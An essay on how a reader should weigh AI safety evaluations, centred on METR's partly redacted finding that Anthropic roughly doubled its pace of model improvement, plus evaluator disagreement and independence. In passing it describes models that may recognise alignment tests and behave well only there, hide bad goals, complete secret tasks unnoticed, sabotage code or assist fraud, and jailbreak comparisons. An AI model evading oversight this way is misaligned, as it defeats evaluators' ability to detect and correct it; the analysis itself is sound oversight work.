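On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings on whether AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic, a question the civil servant's minister might well ask. After eleven weeks working inside the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It added that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the civil servant could read the conclusion but not most of what had persuaded METR of it.

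### What METR saw and what readers can see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work. It held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The records covered unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

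METR's estimate concerns "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

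METR's overall judgement drew on more evidence than the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

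The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR saw but could not publicly describe some key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than in computing power), and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. The table resembles the list that a party to an American lawsuit provides when it withholds documents from the other side. Readers learn roughly what evidence is missing, but not whether it supports the report's conclusion. METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove.

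The published evidence is not a fair sample of the whole. For instance, it includes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff, voting by emoji, said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

METR could publish the table because of rules it had set out on 14 October. These rules let a developer redact non-public information, but they also let METR disclose that the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The absence of a warning is therefore informative. If METR had no right to mention redactions, a report with no warning could be complete or could be missing important evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that the companies had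 redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so the civil servant could read them even though Anthropic's redactions hid the evidence. This makes the Anthropic assessment more trustworthy in one respect than the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, where OpenAI could block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

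### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published the same day as the report, shows how much a public document can differ from the private one. Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in private. It put the factor just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

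The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie, but a reader would probably have thought the company was fairly confident of being below two. That reader might have put the chance of a factor above two at one in twenty, then raised it to one in three after reading the private version. Anthropic left out its own doubt, and disclosing that seems unlikely to have helped a rival train a model. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish the comparison.

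The difference matters because Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. METR called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An evaluator may also agree with a company for reasons that the company did not give. Anthropic's February risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the argument inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the report to rely on, but later evidence, including its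 own tests, persuaded it. A reader who heard only that METR agreed might have thought that it also endorsed Anthropic's argument.

Something similar may be true of METR's own assessment in November. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the index is only "the legible case they are allowed to make", and that the hidden case is stronger. METR did call the redacted evidence the most informative, but it also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the hidden case may not be more decisive.

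### What a reader loses

We usually believe what people tell us without seeing their evidence. The woman buying a used car never saw the brake pads, and a doctor can properly recommend a treatment based on other patients' outcomes without showing anyone their records. If we could never believe a conclusion when the evidence was withheld, hardly anyone could learn from experts. Seeing the estimates of algorithmic progress would not have helped the civil servant much.

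A reader who can't see the evidence loses the protection of other people's scrutiny. Sanford Goldberg's *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now* (2011) examines how people draw conclusions from not having heard something. If a bridge in your city had collapsed this morning, you would probably know by this evening, so if you have heard nothing by then, you may reasonably believe that it is standing. This works only if somebody would have noticed the collapse and reported it, and the news would have reached you by then.

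Suppose that 20% of assessments like METR's contain a serious mistake, and that outside scientists who can see all the evidence expose 70% of such mistakes within a month. If a month passes without complaints, the chance of a serious mistake falls to about 7%. Now suppose that the developer redacts the evidence behind two thirds of the places where a mistake could be. The scientists will then expose only about 23% of mistakes, and a month without complaints lowers the chance only to 16%, even though the civil servant has read the same words in both cases.

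Outsiders can still correct mistakes about what METR published. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, describes the range from 1.3 to 3 as a warning about how much further the pace could accelerate. Anyone can check in the report that METR gave that range to express its uncertainty about the present rate. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could catch a similar mistake about the redacted forecasts.

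In its review of the February report, METR gave as one reason for thinking that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field that nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This was reasonable because Anthropic had released the model, and users who had automated a whole field would have had strong reason to publicize it. The same inference would fail for a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

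### Trusting honesty, trusting judgement

Cotra argues that evaluators should aim for *evidence transparency*, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators such as METR are not lying, but should not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions.

Readers have good reason to treat METR's statements of fact differently from its judgements. A reader who has the facts can form her own judgement, but she has to rely on METR for the facts. Lying also takes a deliberate decision, which colleagues may notice and report. Someone who misjudges ambiguous evidence usually doesn't realize it, and neither do her colleagues if they share her assumptions.

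Cotra expects several benefits from openness. AI companies would learn more about one another's safety work, which they now learn about mainly from publications because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate about standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain from speed than a company's employees do. Readers could tell which evaluators are competent, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

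When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can.

Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the November assessment was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR on the kind of judgement that Cotra wants them to be able to make for themselves. METR admits that they must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. The team was not unanimous, and outsiders cannot tell whether the dissenters disagreed about the redacted evidence.

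Conflicts of interest matter more when the evidence is withheld, because readers can't check the analysis for bias themselves. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Readers have to rely on that colleague to have caught any bias.

Buck Shlegeris calls turning private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", a provisional name that he does not mean as an insult. The term applies when a conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 7 of 10 attacks, readers cannot check the number but can still reason from it, which they cannot do if the evaluator writes only that "based on private facts, things look ok".

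Shlegeris also separates reports that protect the company's secrets from those that protect the evaluator's. He puts METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report in the first group, and the dangerous-capability tests of METR and the UK AI Security Institute in the second. Readers should be more suspicious when the secrets are the company's, because it may be hiding evidence to protect itself from criticism. An evaluator that hides its test questions makes it harder for the company to cheat.

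### Good reasons for secrecy

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

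This is a better argument than a plain appeal to profit. If AI is dangerous partly because it is improving so quickly, a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse. But the argument is also convenient for Anthropic, because almost anything interesting about how it trains its models might help a rival, which would cost the company money. An outsider cannot tell whether safety or profit decided a given redaction. An evaluator could help by saying, for each redaction, whether it thinks a competitor would learn anything useful. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that its own willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

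Anthropic's reason conflicts directly with Cotra's hope that companies will learn from one another, but much more so for some facts than for others. A rival that read about a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring could fix the same weakness in its own, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress might show it where to look for faster ways to train a model. So someone can accept the November redactions without accepting secrecy about monitoring failures. The exception is a weakness that an attacker could still exploit, which can be kept secret until the company fixes it.

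The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions. If a developer trains its model on them, even by accident, the model's score will overstate its ability. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI checked for this in 2024 by writing about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Publishing questions about weapons could also teach an attacker what to try.

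An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret can still help readers judge the test. It can publish a few examples, let another evaluator inspect the rest, and release the old questions when it replaces them. Readers can then see whether the test was any good, although by that time the model they were worried about may be out of date.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that more disclosure produces more trust. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures, she argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. People who know that everything they write will become public may turn evasive. A teacher, for example, may write a bland reference because the pupil will read it. Information helps people place trust well when they can use it to assess what someone has told them.

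By this standard, page count is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long, most of it new material according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, but the key sentence about the factor of two was less informative than it could have been. METR helped readers more by publishing the alternative analyses that gave 1.1 and 2.9, which show how easily the main estimate might be wrong.

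C. Thi Nguyen took O'Neill's argument further in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often have reasons that people without their training can't follow. If they must justify every decision to the public, they may invent reasons that sound better or make only the decisions they can justify publicly. An experienced tester might notice something odd in a model's reasoning and want to spend a month investigating it. If she expects to have to justify that to a parliamentary committee, she may run a standard benchmark instead. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but he thinks it also harms expert work.

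Nguyen's argument is about experts who must satisfy non-experts, so it is a weak objection to Cotra, who mainly wants evaluators to satisfy other scientists. Secrecy can also distort expert work, in much the same way as having to satisfy non-experts does. If an evaluator expects a developer to redact the evaluator's best evidence, it may be tempted to build its case on whatever it can publish, even if other evidence convinced it. METR avoided misleading anyone in this way by stating that its most informative evidence was missing.

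### Parliament asks to see the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full text of METR's assessment. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction, according to Faisal.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied in a letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this general reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

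Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne seems to be right. White's reason was about what rivals would learn, and they would learn nothing from a document that stayed confidential. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR on similar terms. Anthropic could object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, or that members of Parliament would struggle to interpret the material, but White made neither objection in the letter.

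If the committee read the full text and reported that the text supported METR's conclusion, citizens would still not have seen the evidence, but they would have the word of people whom Anthropic did not choose and who do not work in AI safety. That would mainly help someone who suspects METR of being too close to Anthropic. Someone who worries that METR misread the technical evidence would learn little unless the committee had its own expert advisers.

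### What does silence suggest?

A suspicious reader might even conclude that Anthropic is hiding something bad. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments for when such a conclusion is justified.

Suppose five companies sell AI systems whose chances of a serious flaw are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it to buyers. If none of them publishes anything, buyers will assume the average, 3%, for every system. The companies at 1% and 2% then look worse than they are, so they publish. Buyers now know that the silent companies average 4%, which gives the company at 3% a reason to publish. That raises the average for the remaining two to 4.5%, so the company at 4% publishes as well. Only the worst company stays silent, and buyers can work out its figure. Economists call this *unravelling*.

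The conclusion depends on demanding assumptions. Buyers must know that each company has the evidence, and they must agree on what counts as bad news. Companies must be able to prove their figures at no cost and must be unable to fake them. Buyers must also be suspicious enough to assume the worst of a company that says nothing.

When companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, we can no longer assume that publishing does them no harm. Suppose that publishing would also help rivals, and that each company would accept buyers overestimating its risk by up to 1.2 percentage points to avoid this. The companies at 1% and 2% still publish, which leaves a silent group with an average risk of 4%. But the company at 3% would rather be overestimated by one point than help its rivals, so it stays silent and the process stops. Buyers can conclude that a silent company's risk is between 3% and 5%, but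 not that the company is the worst. If the companies would accept an overestimate of three points, none of them publishes, and buyers learn nothing about their systems from the silence.

A company may also be silent because it does not know. Anthropic said nothing for months about its models' break-ins during hacking tests because it had not noticed them. Readers can sometimes rule this out by asking whether the company has looked. The company can usually answer that question without revealing a trade secret.

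Real audiences tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Alan Mathios (2000) studied sales of salad dressing in American shops before and after a law made nutrition labels compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings already labelled them voluntarily before the law. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once they had to be labelled, so some buyers had evidently not assumed the worst. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found the same tendency in an experiment where one player could show a number to another player or hide it. Players mostly hid low numbers, and those who saw no number guessed too high.

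The unravelling argument applies poorly to the evidence that METR saw. METR took that evidence into account, so if METR is honest, Anthropic could not have improved the verdict by redacting unfavourable facts. Selective redaction could mislead only a reader who sets the verdict aside and reasons from the remaining facts. It is also unclear which facts would count as bad news. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Evidence of very rapid progress might have both attracted investors and alarmed regulators.

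The argument applies better to METR's planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Suppose the civil servant had thought there was a 40% chance that the division would embarrass Anthropic. If a company with an embarrassing answer would drop such a check half the time, and any other company a fifth of the time, she should now raise that chance to about 63%. But if both kinds of company would drop it equally often because they consider computing power a trade secret, she should stay at 40%. These figures are invented, and she would have little evidence for choosing between the two cases. She can reasonably be somewhat more suspicious than before, but the dropped check doesn't prove that Anthropic neglects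 safety.

Readers face the same uncertainty when a company admits a lot. The August risk report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic because the company had revealed alarming things that it did not have to. He made this conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Admitting many faults shows that a company is willing to accept some embarrassment, but readers cannot tell whether it has withheld worse ones.

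People who rate AI companies have to decide how to rate those that withhold information. Shlegeris points out that if raters use their best guess, a company doing surprisingly badly will be better off disclosing nothing. If they assume the worst, their ratings will sometimes be wrong, and a company can dismiss them as uninformed. The project AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said that this made the project less credible. A rater could avoid much of this problem by publishing its best guess about a company's security and a separate mark for how much the company discloses.

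### Data, methods and reasoning

How much a redaction should lower a reader's confidence depends on whether it hides the evaluator's data, its methods or its reasoning.

Withholding data usually weakens a report less than withholding other evidence. Suppose the hospital's evaluator planted 80 dosing errors in copies of the drug-order system and reports that its tests caught 79 of them, but withholds the patient records it used. The managers know what the evaluator did and why a high detection rate supports its verdict. They still have to trust that it counted honestly and that the records were realistic, which is a reason to be a little less confident in the report, but not to disregard it.

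Hidden methods are worse, because if the evaluator writes only that it tested the system thoroughly, the managers can't tell whether it ran 50 trials or 300. They could still rely on its verdict if they knew how often it had been wrong in the past, just as a juror can rely on a fingerprint examiner whose methods she doesn't understand. Without such a record, an evaluator that hides its methods gives them hardly any reason to believe it.

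Withholding the reasoning behind a count matters little, because counting involves little reasoning. But when an evaluator judges that the risk of catastrophe is low, the reasoning is most of what the evaluator contributes. If readers can't see it, neither they nor any expert they consult can notice that the evaluator forgot a danger or gave too much weight to a weak test. A record of past success can't make up for this, because nobody has much of a record in judging catastrophic risks. Such a judgement may still justify readers in becoming slightly more confident that the risk is low, but it does not justify simply believing it.

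An undisclosed omission is more damaging than any of these, because readers do not know to discount the report. If they later learn that a developer could remove unfavourable findings without saying so, they can no longer treat the absence of such findings as good news.

METR described its methods fairly fully in the November assessment, but Anthropic kept much of the data confidential, so METR could not explain part of its reasoning. The civil servant should therefore not believe all of METR's claims equally. The index supports the claim that progress has sped up, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates was slightly above 1. The claim that the rate has roughly doubled depends more heavily on the hidden evidence. The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is the least secure, because METR called it a guess and Anthropic's own staff, who could see all the evidence, did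 not agree on a figure.

Whether the missing evidence matters to the minister depends on the decision. Suppose new rules for AI companies would take two years to pass. In that time, Anthropic would make 2.6 years' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old rate, four years' worth at twice the rate, and six years' worth at three times the rate. If the minister would want to start at once even in the slowest case, the civil servant can advise that without seeing the redacted evidence. But if the proposal is to limit how far companies may use AI to develop AI, its value depends on how much of the acceleration AI is causing. The civil servant would then have good reason to ask that someone outside METR and Anthropic see the redacted evidence before the minister relies on the 80%.

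## What should you believe when evaluators disagree?

The hospital's managers have one favourable report on the drug-order system. Suppose they ask a second evaluator to test the system, and it fails. They cannot believe both verdicts. Goldman points out that a general right to believe what one is told is "of no help whatever" here, because it supports both speakers equally. The managers have to learn more about the evaluators and their reports, starting with whether the two really disagree.

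### Reports that only seem to conflict

Two evaluators may disagree because they tested different versions of a system, asked different questions or applied different thresholds, or because one tried harder to bring out the system's abilities. If one tested the drug-order system in March and the other did so after an update in May, both verdicts could be right.

People argued this way about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking and had caused no catastrophe. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the two sides were often talking about different things.

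Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, and those two were very close. Anthropic released a stronger version to outside organisations. On Epoch AI's index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, the released version was about seven months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Many of the benchmarks people first used to compare the models were also too easy to separate them, since both scored near the maximum.

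Even one evaluator's results can seem to conflict. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI cites a later result from the same institute, in which the released version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Evaluators can also disagree because they put in different amounts of effort. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each simulated attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an evaluator with a lower limit would have found it less capable. Scoring rules can make an even bigger difference. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's index measure how often a single attempt succeeds, but one of OpenAI's tests counts a success if any of 12 attempts works. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts would score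 10% under the first rule and about 72% under the second (1 − 0.9¹²).

Finding a weakness in software is a different skill from exploiting it. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance at exploiting weaknesses but could not tell how much better it was at finding them. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, so people were also looking much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it outdid earlier tools. This is a real disagreement that a closer reading of the reports won't settle. Someone could test it by giving an older model the same budget and seeing what it finds.

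Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos at both skills. This may not contradict Epoch AI, whose comparison used the ordinary GPT-5.5. To tell, a reader would need to know which version of Mythos the testers used and whether their tests were hard enough to show a difference.

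### Rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) compared two Claude models with four of its own, and no model was safest on every test. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user's messages conflicted with them. They were generally worse than OpenAI's o3 at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. On questions that tend to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Buyers could choose different models based on these results, depending on whether they care more about avoiding wrong answers or about getting an answer at all.

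The comparison was also somewhat unfair. For the test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for prompts that worked against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. Nobody had searched for Claude's weak points, which may partly explain its good score. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions.

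The companies did both find that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. This finding deserves more confidence than any ranking from either company, because rivals with their own tests have little reason to copy each other. They could still have made the same mistake. Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

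### The same verdict for different reasons

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with both conclusions but found serious faults in both arguments.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR judged the parts of the argument separately. Anthropic had described eight ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed that five of them added little risk, but only "mostly" agreed about the other three, because Anthropic's case there relied on alignment tests that the model might have recognised as tests. METR was also "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from those tests.

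METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with some improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three called it likely and two said it was already possible. After following up with these five, Anthropic concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds, and it reported that none of the 16 thought the model could do this. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

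The same survey was the main evidence in Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI might automate research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a worse problem with the survey. Its most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have ticked that box while believing that the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

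METR also thought the argument was too narrow because it considered only full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low.

Even so, METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the model's record in public use. Anthropic's evidence alone probably would not have persuaded METR.

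METR's criticisms are only moderate evidence of its independence, because criticising the reasons for a verdict harms a company much less than rejecting the verdict.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the survey at the centre of Anthropic's argument was weak evidence. Most of the remaining support for the conclusion is METR's own, and the rest includes unpublished information from Anthropic that METR found meaningful but not sufficient. The reader should therefore not count Anthropic's argument and METR's agreement as two full sources of support.

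Most importantly, METR's reason for agreeing may not apply to the next model. Suppose an evaluator tells the hospital that the manufacturer's tests were poor, but that other hospitals have used the drug-order system for six months without an accident. That is reassuring about the present version, but a new version will come with the same poor tests and no record of safe use. Likewise, an evaluator judging an AI model on the day of its release cannot rely on months of safe public use.

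Correcting one experiment can also change how much you should trust others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 had seemed worryingly good at completing secret tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had faults and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had faults nobody had caught.

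### When a second opinion adds nothing

Suppose the hospital's original evaluator, Arden, and its new one, Boyle, each pass 95% of sound systems and 30% of flawed ones. Of 1,000 systems, 200 of them flawed, Arden passes 760 sound systems and 60 flawed ones.

If Boyle then tests those 820 systems and makes its mistakes independently of Arden's, it will pass 722 of the sound ones and 18 of the flawed ones. A system that passes both evaluators then has an 18 in 740 chance of being flawed, or about 2.4%. If Boyle just repeats Arden's verdicts, it will pass all 820, and the chance will stay at 7.3%.

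If Boyle works independently and fails the system, the chance of a flaw rises to just over 52%, because Boyle would fail 38 of the sound systems that Arden passed and 42 of the flawed ones. A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass because these evaluators often pass flawed systems but seldom fail sound ones.

The 2.4% figure requires *conditional independence*, which means that once you know whether the system is flawed, learning Arden's verdict doesn't help you predict Boyle's. The verdicts can still be related, and two good evaluators will usually agree because both are responding to the same system.

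Goldman proves the general point with a short calculation. Let H be the claim that the system is sound, and let X and Y stand for Arden and Boyle each endorsing H. The likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The part before the multiplication sign is what Arden's endorsement is worth alone, and the part after it is what Boyle's adds. If Boyle always follows Arden, the second part is 1 divided by 1, so Boyle's endorsement changes nothing. Boyle's endorsement can be worthless even if Boyle sometimes disagrees with Arden. If Boyle agrees with Arden 80% of the time whether or not the system is sound, the second part is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls someone in Boyle's position a *non-discriminating reflector*.

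Goldman's examples are a guru with slavish followers and a rumour heard from four people who all got it from one source. He accepts that a second opinion can add something in two ways. Boyle might run its own tests, or it might study Arden's reasoning, think of objections Arden missed, and find that they fail. METR's reviews of Anthropic partly do the second, so they can add real support even though they began from the company's own documents.

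The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent, and side with the majority, unless the novice knows otherwise. Goldman replied that people in one field often learn from the same third parties, and that novices may well know this. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists.

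Goldman's proof takes Arden's reliability as given. If several careful hospitals follow Arden because its past verdicts turned out to be right, their trust gives the managers some evidence that Arden is reliable in general, but it doesn't give them a new test of this system.

Suppose Boyle copies Arden's verdict half the time and does its own work the other half, and the managers cannot tell which it did. If Arden passes the system, a pass from Boyle then lowers the chance of a flaw only to 5.0%. A fail from Boyle still raises it to just over 52%, because Boyle can disagree with Arden only when it has done its own work. Managers who suspect evaluators of copying should therefore give less weight to their verdicts only when they agree.

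Evaluators may also miss the same flaws without communicating. Suppose, as before, that one third of flawed systems have subtle flaws and the rest have obvious ones. Each evaluator misses 80% of subtle flaws and 5% of obvious ones, so each still passes 30% of flawed systems overall. But a second pass now lowers the chance of a flaw only to 5.6%, because most of the flawed systems that Arden passes have subtle flaws that Boyle will probably miss too. A third pass from a similar evaluator would lower it only to 4.7%. If the three evaluators were fully independent, the chance would be 0.8%, low enough even for the hospital that sends orders straight to the pumps.

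### How independent are AI evaluators?

Some AI evaluators share tests. Epoch AI lists results from a hacking test by Irregular that appear in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Google calls it a "v2" third-party benchmark in its report, so a reader could easily take it for a different test. Using the same test makes models easier to compare, but if the test leaves out a kind of attack, all four companies' reports will leave it out too.

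Evaluators also share data. Epoch AI's index includes results from the UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Epoch AI and the UK institute agree about Mythos Preview, that is partly because they use the same numbers.

Evaluators and developers also share methods and ideas. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes test environments that the company built with Apollo Research. If Apollo later uses similar tests on an OpenAI model, its results will be a weaker check on OpenAI's own. Staff of both Anthropic and the UK institute helped write *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Joint work like this can improve everyone's tests, but it also makes the two organisations more likely to look for the same failures.

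In March, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the sabotage report while preparing its own review, and disclosed that it had done so. The draft probably helped METR find problems. But if both reviews missed the same danger, METR may have missed it because the draft drew its attention elsewhere.

Some evaluators share funders. Coefficient Giving, which funded the centre where METR began, has also made grants to Epoch AI and Apollo Research. A common donor is more likely to favour people who already agree about which dangers are worth testing for than to make two teams misread a test result in the same way.

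The American and British governments' AI safety institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 together in 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they ran "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work is a good way to cover more ground, but where the tests addressed different questions, each answer still depended on one team, so the joint report did not provide a second opinion on every finding.

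The model itself may be the most serious source of error that evaluators share. If a flawed model recognises tests and behaves well in them, every evaluator that relies on such tests may pass it, even if the evaluators have no staff, funding or methods in common. A useful second opinion would then need a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in real use.

Evaluators could make their disagreements easier to judge by stating which tests they shared with other evaluators and whose conclusions they saw before reaching their own.

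### Should evaluators meet in the middle?

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between *epistemic peers*. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey adopts Adam Elga's definition, under which your peer on a question is someone you think is as likely as you are to be mistaken about it.

David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and they have been equally accurate in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Elga (2007) also defends this kind of *conciliatory* view. He argues that if you could favour your own answer whenever you disagreed with a peer, you could conclude from frequent disagreement alone that you were the better judge, which would be absurd because you would have learned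 nothing about who was right.

Thomas Kelly (2005) defended a *steadfast* view, on which the friend who did the sum correctly may stand by the answer. The figures on the bill still support $43, even though somebody else made a mistake. A conciliator can reply that the friend who made the mistake would feel just as entitled to stand firm. But many able philosophers reject conciliatory views, so anyone who holds one seems bound to become less confident in it.

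METR and Anthropic are not clearly peers, because Anthropic knew far more about Opus 4.6 and METR had less to gain from a favourable answer. They could also share evidence, which was better than standing firm or splitting the difference. After Anthropic privately answered METR's questions, METR dropped several objections and judged others less serious.

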